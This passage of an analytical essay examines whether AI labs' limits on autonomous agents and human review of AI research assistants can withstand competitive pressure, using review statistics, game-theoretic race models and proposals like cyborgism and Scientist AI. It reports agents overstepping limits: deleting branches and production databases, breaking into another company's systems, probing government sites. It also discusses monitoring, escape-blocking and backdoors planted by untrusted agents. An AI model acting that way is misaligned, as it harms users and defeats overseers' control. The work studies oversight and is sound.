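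Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three Claude models released during the study, but could not separate it from the steady growth in use of the tools. They found as large an effect on output at a test date in August 2025, when no new model had appeared, as at the real releases. The quality figures give some support to the explanation based on better models, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But reversals are a crude measure that can miss slow-growing defects, and the study covered only one company, which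 had unlimited AI budgets and an explicit target.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers a larger sample, public code from 224 organizations involved in AI. Among changes with no detectable use of AI, the share reviewed by someone other than the author held steady at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people. Review was rarest for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. Their rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when the researchers followed a fixed set of active projects. In this sample, the volume of code seems to matter more than whether an AI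 wrote it.

Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that rising volume pushes teams towards automated review. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor writing about another vendor's data, reports a 31.3% rise in changes merged without any review and attributes it to reviewers being overloaded. It says no policy had changed at those companies.

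Surveys of companies' rules give a less consistent picture. JumpCloud's *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the share of organizations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share letting agents take such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells software for managing access to company systems and products for controlling agents, so it benefits when customers find these numbers alarming.

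The consulting firm KPMG, which advises companies on AI governance, found a trend in the opposite direction. Its *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 63% of organizations required people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), 57% of respondents planned a narrower arrangement for the next 6 to 12 months, in which people validate outputs without overseeing each action. That figure fell to 52% in the *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). The Q2 survey had 204 respondents, all leaders of large US companies, so the fall could easily be chance. Three-quarters of them said that pressure to show value to investors or the board would influence their AI strategy.

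The JumpCloud and KPMG findings conflict partly because the questions differed. JumpCloud asked about review before a high-risk action, and KPMG asked about checking what the agent produces. A company can stop approving actions and start requiring someone to sign off on the result. That matches the move from approval prompts to review at the end of a run, and an executive could truthfully report it as an increase in human oversight. But the company that He and colleagues studied was also looking less closely at results, and a rule that a person must validate every output is little evidence of how long that person spends on it.

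Developers report more caution than Anthropic's usage figures suggest. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems. The survey's figures on daily use are not useful evidence of market pressure. Only 28% of academic researchers used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers, and Stack Overflow suggested that researchers' lack of workplace productivity goals might be one reason. But students also lack those goals, and 38% of them used agents daily.

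### Where limits stayed or tightened

Competition does not always loosen limits. Anthropic gave its most valuable customers looser settings later than others. When it made auto mode the default in August, it left Enterprise customers and those using its programming interface on the old default, planning to switch them within about a month, so that administrators had time to review the change. In October, when it extended auto mode to most of its other apps, it again promised Enterprise administrators notice before their default changed. OpenAI (2026) told businesses in May that their security teams need to control what agents can access and when a human must approve an action. A supplier that ignored such requirements could lose the contract.

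Some customers keep manual approval where mistakes would be expensive or embarrassing. In Vorwerck's article, an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each step himself when Claude works on live infrastructure. Zhou reviews comments on colleagues' code before Claude posts them. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These exceptions are small, but all three were enthusiastic users with good reason to want speed.

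Accidents have also led makers to add restrictions, though usually of a different kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of cases where agents went further than users intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a project. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such actions. Auto mode also suspends broad rules that users have written allowing shell commands and Python programs. Switching to it therefore tightened the limits for users who had written such rules or who usually bypassed permissions.

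In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and even entire production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or auto-review. According to the statement reproduced in Willison (2026), the model tries to redefine the setting that identifies the user's home directory and mistakenly deletes the directory itself. The accidents strengthen the case for sandboxes and automated review more than the case for approval prompts, since many of these users had presumably turned on full access to avoid such prompts.

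### Separating rivalry from capability

None of this evidence isolates the effect of one maker's decisions on another's. There is no clear public example of a company loosening its limits after losing customers to a competitor, without a new model or safeguard to justify the change. Makers released new models, added safeguards and watched users disable prompts in the same months. Claude Code's longest turns lengthened steadily, which suggests that capability was not the only cause, but fatigue and changing habits could explain this as well as competition could.

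The companies' internal use of their agents is a rough comparison, because their staff are not customers a competitor could win over. By the end of April 2026, auto-review accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop version processed inside OpenAI, and Anthropic uses auto mode as the default for its staff. Both companies found long unattended runs useful for their own work, so product rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, though they may have adopted these runs partly to keep up in research.

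The safeguards explanation fits the August decision better than it fits the original preview. When Anthropic first described how auto mode worked, its check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action, and it aimed the feature mainly at people who were already skipping permission prompts. By August it was comparing auto mode with the average user, who approved nearly everything, and this carelessness made it easier to show that removing the prompts was safe.

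Capability and market pressure also reinforce each other. A better model can work usefully for longer without interruption, so each pause for approval loses more potential work. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models are better at judging which actions are risky, which makes human approval easier to replace. A company could still keep its old approval rules and use a better model to do the same work with fewer mistakes. Demand for more output makes that choice unattractive, and the evidence for this demand is stronger within companies that use agents than in competition between the companies that make them.

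Competition probably led makers to introduce the new defaults sooner and to advertise long runs. Without it, better models and users tired of approval prompts would still have loosened the limits, perhaps more slowly. A laboratory that restricts its AI research assistants should therefore expect the first pressure to come from its own researchers, who can see how much work each prompt delays.

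## The case that self-imposed limits will not hold

A laboratory's managers can overrule researchers who want fewer prompts, as long as the delays do the laboratory little harm. People who expect self-imposed limits to fail argue that competition makes the harm too great. In their view, agents with more freedom produce more, so a laboratory that limits its agents falls behind and will sooner or later drop any rule it is free to drop. Much of this argument predates coding agents.

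### Why agents displace tools

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, whereas an agent would also carry out the action. A tool is the extreme case of a limited agent, because a person takes every step that changes anything.

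Branwen first argues that agents win economically because a person in the loop becomes the slowest part of the process. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. A laboratory's approval rule also limits output more as the AI improves, even if the rule stays the same. Suppose a job takes an agent ten hours and its supervisor one hour of approvals. Removing the approvals saves one hour in eleven. If a new model does the agent's part in one hour, the same approvals take half the total time, and removing them doubles the output.

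The overseer may also make the results worse. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By his account, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess suits his argument unusually well because every game has a clear result, whereas a laboratory cannot so easily find out whether its reviewers are improving its alignment research.

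His other premise is that agents learn better because they can choose what to study. Suppose a system must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer switches from no to yes. With examples picked at random, it needs about a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can pick each example itself, it halves the remaining range every time and needs about ten. Branwen cites theoretical results like this and the Go program AlphaGo, which learned to predict human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself. He adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

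This premise counts against some limits much more than others. Most of Branwen's examples are choices about data, computation and experiments. A laboratory can leave those choices to an assistant and still restrict what the assistant can reach, as Chen and colleagues did. It would lose the advantage Branwen describes if a person had to select every experiment, but it would lose little of that advantage from a review after 48 hours.

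Companies now sell agents, so Branwen was right about the general direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that laboratories make AI agentic because users want it. But agents can be more or less limited, and Branwen's argument does not settle how far companies will loosen those limits. He concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks "the pressure will always be there". Whether a limit survives that pressure depends on how much a laboratory loses by being slower.

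### What makes competitors take more risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level p between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus p, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability p. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds a competitor's success.

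Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth pe more to it than losing. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

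p = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − p. Each later row of the table changes one feature of the first row.

| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% |
| Five teams | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.75 | 33% |
| Capabilities range up to 1.5 | 25% |
| Each team knows its own capability | 67% |
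| Every team knows every team's capability | 67% |

When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. This part of the model applies well to autonomy limits. If unrestricted agents produce only slightly more than limited ones, a team can make up the difference with better researchers or more computing power. If unrestricted agents produce several times as much, skill matters less, and teams face the same pressure to drop the limits as they do to skip precautions when μ is low.

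The last two rows are the surprising ones. When all the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. Two teams that know they are almost level therefore take almost no precautions. Companies that advertise how long their agents can run give their competitors some of this information. But Armstrong and colleagues also find that when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

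Sharing the research itself may have the opposite effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. A laboratory has a reason to hurry when it knows a competitor is close, but it has much less to gain from hurrying if it also has the competitor's results.

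The 2013 model assumes one race with one winner, which makes losing far worse than it is for most companies. The second-best maker of coding agents, for example, still has customers. The pressure to drop limits may therefore not remain when competitors divide the market.

### Two laboratories and one prize

Suppose two laboratories have the same staff and computing power. Each chooses either limited agents, which produce an output of 1, or unrestricted agents, which produce an output of g, called the output gap. The laboratories divide a prize worth 1 in proportion to their output. If they make the same choice, each gets half. If only one drops its limits, it gets g/(g+1) and the other gets 1/(g+1).

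A laboratory whose competitor keeps its limits gains g/(g+1) − 1/2 by dropping its own. If the competitor has already dropped its limits, the gain is 1/2 − 1/(g+1). Both expressions come to

(g − 1) / (2(g + 1))

so the incentive is the same whatever the other laboratory does. For g = 3 the gain is 0.25, or a quarter of the whole prize. For g = 1.1 it is about 0.02.

So far, dropping the limits has had no downside in the model. Now suppose that a laboratory with unrestricted agents suffers an expected loss c, for instance from accidents that damage its own systems or reputation. It also does harm s to its competitor, perhaps through an incident that brings regulation on both or a dangerous AI that threatens both. With g = 3, c = 0.05 and s = 0.10, the payoffs are as follows.

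| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limits** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.15, B 0.70 |
| **A drops its limits** | A 0.70, B 0.15 | A 0.35, B 0.35 |

Whatever B does, A gets 0.20 more by dropping its limits, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both drop their limits and each gets 0.35 instead of 0.50. They still divide the prize equally, but each now suffers harm from its own accidents and the other's.

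A laboratory does better to drop its limits whenever (g−1)/(2(g+1)) is greater than c. The harm s does not appear in this condition because the laboratory making the choice does not bear it. A larger s therefore makes the outcome worse for both laboratories without giving either a reason to keep its limits. If g is 1.1 and the costs stay the same, the gain of 0.02 is less than the private cost of 0.05, and each laboratory does better to keep its limits even if the other does not. Dropping them becomes the better choice once g exceeds 1.22. With a private cost of 0.25, g would have to exceed 3. With a private cost above 0.5, the limits would hold at any output gap, since the gain can never reach half the prize.

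*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the benefits by the same formula, with speed in place of output. Its teams meet over many rounds. Precautions reduce a team's net benefit, and a team that skips them gets the larger share only if nobody finds out that it did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of harm that laboratories do not bear. In its illustrative calculation, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the added risk of catastrophe if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%. The rest comes from the hazard that each laboratory's speed imposes on the others, so even laboratories with no interest in beating one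 another would go faster than a common rule would allow.

The two-laboratory example leaves out a lot, including some things that favour limits. It has only one round, but if the laboratories chose again every year, each could keep its limits on condition that the other did. With the numbers in the table, that arrangement holds if each laboratory values next year's payoff at 57% or more of this year's. Each would also have to be able to tell whether the other had cheated, which is difficult when the agents work inside the company. And each would have to be able to catch up after a year of lost output, which recursive self-improvement could make impossible.

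Other omitted factors weigh against limits. The example assumes a fixed prize, but unrestricted agents might enlarge the market. If the market grew by more than 30% when both laboratories dropped their limits, both would be better off and there would be no dilemma between them. The example also does not count harm to people outside the two companies, who might still be worse off.

The example also treats limits as all or nothing. A real laboratory could remove approval prompts but keep its test data sealed, and perhaps get most of the extra output for a small part of the risk. Finally, g is meant to measure useful work, but managers see only apparent work. If unrestricted assistants produce many results that later prove wrong, the true gap is smaller than the visible one, but a laboratory may still be tempted to drop its limits because of the gap it sees.

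### When only safety research is limited

Even people who care mainly about safety have a reason to object to limits on alignment assistants. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months of capability research and 12 months of alignment research for each new model, and the two teams work in parallel. It gives its capability researchers unrestricted agents, which cut their work to four months. Out of caution, it limits the alignment assistants, which cut alignment research only to eight months. The first model is then ready four months before the laboratory knows how to align it. The laboratory can leave its capability team idle half the time, or it can use models that it does not yet know how to align. If the capability team never waits, the gap grows to a year by the third model.

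This is a mild case of the imbalance Carlsmith fears between his two feedback loops. He thinks keeping safety work at human speed would be a "recipe for disaster", unless the problem needs little work or developers hold capabilities back. He proposes aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

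Carlsmith's argument for this goal compares two routes to a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. People could do all the alignment research themselves, or first build the automated researcher and let it help. Building the researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could succeed alone, they could also succeed this way, and probably faster. This route might also work in cases where people alone would fail. He finds the alternatives no more reassuring, including hoping that the problem is easy, a long global pause, and using AI to develop computer emulations of human brains that could do the research.

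Alignment assistants may also start at a disadvantage. Some research is judged by whether a number goes up, and some, which Carlsmith calls normal science, can be tested by experiment. But some alignment research is what he calls conceptual: neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, and people have to judge an argument by thinking about it. He expects this part to be the hardest to automate. If agents speed up capability research more than alignment research even with equal freedom, limiting only the agents that work on alignment widens the gap.

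But this is an argument for automating alignment research, which is compatible with limits on the assistants. Carlsmith still considers restraint on capabilities extremely important, because rushing through alignment research while AI is rapidly improving itself would be dangerous. And if an assistant takes four months to produce convincing but mistaken evidence of safety, its speed only leads the laboratory to deploy a dangerous model sooner. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about errors that reviewers miss suggests this could happen without sabotage.

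A laboratory could also close the gap by limiting its capability agents. In the example, if their part also took eight months, both teams would finish together, but the laboratory would be slower than a competitor that limited neither team's agents. The safety argument for unrestricted assistants therefore depends on the commercial argument, since it assumes that no laboratory can slow capability research and stay competitive.

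In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He immediately added that he was not saying that greatly accelerating such research was the right choice for the research community as a whole. His description fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which one course seems necessary for the company but another might be better for everyone.

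The statement is good evidence of motive, but it concerns the direction of research, not how often a person must check an agent's work. In the same essay, Pachocki wants people to stay involved in the process, says OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling if necessary, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also has a reason to hurry that is unrelated to market share, the need for strong AI to defend against attacks by other AI.

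His essay also suggests that a laboratory would find it hard to apply different limits to safety and capability research. He writes that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general progress, citing, for example, the use of human feedback in training, which was key to the first AI assistants. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that an automated alignment researcher and an AI that improves itself require very similar technical advances. A laboratory that loosens the limits on its AI assistants for safety research may therefore loosen them for capability research too.

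### Costly accidents and unequal competitors

The strength of the commercial argument depends on the private cost c, which laboratories began to incur in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute.

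In September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and it expected to have to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Four weeks later, the company announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

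These pauses allow a very rough estimate of c. OpenAI's two pauses total about six weeks, or 12% of a year. If the company lost 12% of its half of the prize as a result, c would be 0.06, and dropping the limits would still benefit it for any output gap above 1.27. The true value of c could be lower, because only some training stopped and Anthropic was also losing time, which reduces the damage to OpenAI's relative position. It could be much higher if an accident turned customers or regulators against the company. Nolan describes both companies as competing to appear attentive to safety while worrying that customers would leave for a more capable product.

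The accidents also led to limits that barely reduce agents' output. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. Neither measure makes an agent wait for a person while it is behaving normally. Accidents give laboratories less reason to keep people involved in judging research. A break-in at another company soon becomes public, but a flawed safety result may go unnoticed or never be traced to the assistant that produced it.

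Laboratories also differ in size and progress, which changes the calculation. Suppose that laboratory A produces four times as much as B when both have limits, and that g is again 3. A gets 80% of the prize. If A alone drops its limits, its share rises to 92%, a gain of only 0.12. If B alone drops its limits, it gains 0.23. With a private cost of 0.15 for each, B has a reason to drop its limits first, but A does not. Once B has dropped its limits, A's share falls to 57%, and A then has a reason to drop its own because doing so would regain 0.23.

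*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar division of roles in a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment. In one pattern, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what current safety knowledge supports, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The pause would give a leading laboratory time for careful human review. However, both firms racing can also be an equilibrium, where neither gains by slowing down alone. This is possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

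*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It models a race between two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and argues that self-interest could lead them to stop. Much depends on how bad it is to come second. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The model sets the safety level of a country that races at 0.85. Suppose this means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. If W is 0.1, losing a safe race is worth 0.9, while racing is worth 0.85 even to a country certain to win. A laboratory that believes second place is nearly as good as first can make the same calculation about its self-imposed limits. Pachocki's remark about staying at the frontier suggests that OpenAI does not believe second place is nearly as good.

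Followers may also behave less cautiously than the payoffs alone would suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player who went furthest won a prize but risked a setback. Unsafe development paid more in every round for leaders and followers alike, yet players who had fallen behind chose it more often. The players were competing for small sums, whereas executives have advisers, shareholders and more time to think. Still, the result suggests that the first laboratory to drop its limits is likely to be one that is behind. In the example above, the leader loses its reason to keep its limits once the follower drops its own.

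## The case that human-directed assistants can stay competitive

People who expect limits to last argue that someone who chooses the questions and judges the answers improves the research as well as slowing it. The commercial argument is mainly about the delay. If the improvement is large enough, a laboratory loses little by keeping people in charge, because the output gap is measured in useful work.

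### Tools that leave the choices to a person

*Cyborgism* (Dupuis and Janus, 2023) proposed speeding up alignment research without using agents. Language models of the time made poor agents because they lost track of long texts, pursued no steady goal, had little information about their current situation and behaved erratically. Dupuis and Janus saw these weaknesses as a kind of protection, since fixing them would bring dangerous agents closer. They wanted to leave the models as they were and have a human researcher supply the missing purpose and continuity.

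Their method uses a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to be a helpful assistant. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, built an interface called Loom that produces several continuations of a text and displays them as branches of a tree. A researcher might start a dialogue in which two critics discuss a new training method. She reads ten continuations, follows the one in which a critic raises an objection new to her, and asks for ten more from there. Janus usually made a new choice within a paragraph, and sometimes generated a hundred continuations before choosing. Erratic output is a serious fault in a commercial chatbot, which has to avoid bad answers, but it matters less to someone who needs one good idea and can discard the rest.

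There was little evidence that this speeds up research. Janus reported that GPT-3 was too weak to help much with alignment directly, and that the main benefit had been a better understanding of how language models behave.

In the comments on the proposal, one reader predicted that agents would outcompete it because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job can get when part of it stays slow. Another reader applied the rule to research. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it instantly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

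1 / (1 − p)

As in Branwen's argument about human oversight, the work left to the person limits the speedup. A researcher who delegates 90% of the work can become at most ten times faster, a limit that doesn't apply to an agent working alone. The first reader would have been very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%.

One commenter conceded that fully automated AI would win eventually, but argued that nobody knew how far human-steered AI could go before then, so people should build tools that keep them involved for as long as possible. Another pointed out that the ceiling on a human-machine team's speed also limits harm, since a team that goes wrong cannot improve itself at machine speed. Neither reply shows that a laboratory could rely on such tools indefinitely without falling behind. A better answer is that Amdahl's law takes the list of tasks as given. An hour that a researcher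 spends crossing out the useless half of the list counts as a delay by this measure, though it may save a week of work.

Dupuis and Janus themselves worried that more useful systems tend to be more agentic. A designer can improve a missile's shape and aim, but to make it much more accurate she has to let it steer itself. They also expected people to be tempted to record how researchers steer a model and then automate the steering. Loom saves every branch a researcher follows or abandons, which would be good training data for this.

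Developers have since fixed most of the shortcomings that made 2023 models poor agents. The case for cyborgism now depends on people making better choices than agents do, and choosing from a model's suggestions does not guarantee that. Advanced-chess players chose from a chess engine's suggestions in much the same way, and according to Branwen, their mistakes came to decide games.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

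Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a different kind of assistant called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they would build a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. For example, the system would learn from an old advertisement that someone claimed smoking was harmless, and would separately estimate how likely the claim was to be true.

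To help with research, the system would suggest the experiments likely to remove the most uncertainty. Suppose a model often abandons correct answers, and it is equally likely that training rewarded agreement with the user or that the model is unsure of its answers. A researcher could challenge the model on a question it always gets right. If the chance that it backs down is 90% under the first explanation and 10% under the second, one trial removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the chances were 60% and 50%, the trial would remove less than 0.01 bits. People would then run the chosen experiment and add the result to the data.

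Scientist AI would help choose experiments but leave people to carry them out. This division of labour is almost the reverse of the one in Claude Code, where people make most of the planning decisions and the agent does most of the execution. Relying on people to carry out experiments could be slow in a field where agents already run them overnight.

Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI would be especially valuable for safety research because people could trust it. An untrusted agent that helps design its successor might insert a back door that nobody detects. But they acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do, acting on the answer and feeding back the results. A company under competitive pressure would have an obvious reason to do this. They also write that competition favours more autonomous systems, and they don't claim that Scientist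 AI would win an unregulated race. They write that only global coordination can solve the problem, though a safer way to get AI's benefits might make countries readier to agree.

The idea has produced more theory than software. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In simplified form, it gives the bound

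P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They say what the data-processing step must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. The bound also does not cover agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

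LawZero reports in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that such agents are now part of its own research. In July the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources for training and testing parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI. Laboratories cannot yet choose Scientist AI as a research assistant in 2026, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, reports critics' concern that it may arrive too late to matter.

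### What OpenAI changed in June 2026

OpenAI's leaders have also said that people should keep directing the work. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) rejected a future in which AI automates everything, calling it unfulfilling and dangerous. They wrote that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, and that a key part of it will be "deciding what is worth doing".

OpenAI also reworded its goal for March 2028. The earlier goal was a fully autonomous "legitimate AI researcher", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In the June version, AI may by then be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder leaves open whether OpenAI changed the goal for technical or social reasons. If it did so because its models were not good enough, it could change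 the goal back when they improve.

The new wording does not specify how large a significant fraction is or how long an agent may work alone. The first of OpenAI's three main goals is still to "build an automated AI researcher", although Altman and Pachocki want it to stay steerable and accountable. They also describe the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape". The statement shows that the heads of a leading laboratory see a lasting role for people in choosing goals, but it commits OpenAI to little else.

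In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) had taken a firmer position. They studied agent products, industry surveys and news reports to see how benefits and risks change over five levels of model control, from a program that simply prints a model's answer to a model that writes and runs new code. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some of it. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy, although their analysis suggests that greater autonomy can make agents more efficient and helpful.

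It is hard to tell which of today's agents the paper would rule out. Its scale puts any model that creates and runs its own code at the top, which would include Claude Code and Codex. But elsewhere it defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent in a secure sandbox might not meet that definition. Under the second definition, a company could follow the paper's advice and still let agents work for days. The paper responds to people who expect full autonomy to bring scientific or economic gains, but not to a company that expects its competitors to build such agents anyway.

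### Is good judgement the scarce input?

None of these authors makes a full commercial case for human direction, but their arguments suggest one. Good judgement about what to try and what to believe is scarcer than the labour needed to test ideas. Errors found late cost more than the reviews that would have caught them. People have to understand alignment results to use them, and a safety team needs its colleagues' trust as well as high output.

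Human judgement about which experiments to run is worth more when experiments are expensive. Suppose researchers choose the experiments at one laboratory, and 30% turn out to be useful. At another, unrestricted agents choose, and 10% are useful. If experiments are so expensive that each laboratory can afford only 100 a month, the researchers' laboratory gets 30 useful ones and the agents' laboratory gets 10. If experiments are cheap enough for the agents to run 1,000, their laboratory gets 100 useful ones, while the other still gets 30 because its researchers have time to choose only 100.

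| Situation | Useful experiments when people choose | Useful experiments when agents choose | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly experiments | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Cheap experiments | 30 | 100 | 3.3 |
| Costly experiments, agents choose as well as people | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Cheap experiments, agents choose as well as people | 30 | 300 | 10 |

When experiments need a lot of computing power, the laboratory directed by people produces three times as much useful work as the one run by agents. If the agents chose experiments as well as the researchers do, the two would be level, because computing power, not people's time, limits both. The human-directed laboratory would fall behind only if the agents had better judgement than the researchers. When experiments need little computing power, the agents can make up for poor choices by running more of them.

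*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast between fields. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, and systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik proposes that biomedical scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses against the results.

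Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Chen and colleagues' agents could test each method at little cost, so many poor guesses did little harm. Testing a method on the largest models costs far more, so a laboratory has good reason to let its best researchers choose which methods to test. The table is also based on the assumption that someone can recognize a useful result. If a program can do that, the agents keep their advantage in volume, but if people must review all 1,000 results, they will again delay the work.

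But agents' judgement has been improving. The AI Scientist, a system built by researchers at Sakana AI and several universities, goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of its manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept work more readily than the main conference, and one accepted paper is weak evidence of how often the system's ideas are good. The progress on METR's test of evaluation design is stronger evidence, because that task is closer to alignment research. A laboratory that relies on its people's better judgement should expect that advantage to shrink.

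### The cost of finding errors late

When an agent works in many steps, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracing and fixing such mistakes can be slow, difficult and stressful enough to cancel out the time the agent saved. They cite a false alarm in 1980 as an example of a timely check. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

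Whether a review pays for itself is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a research plan has a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw, and a two-hour review would catch half of such flaws. If a flaw that goes unnoticed until the end costs researchers 100 hours, the review saves on average

0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 hours

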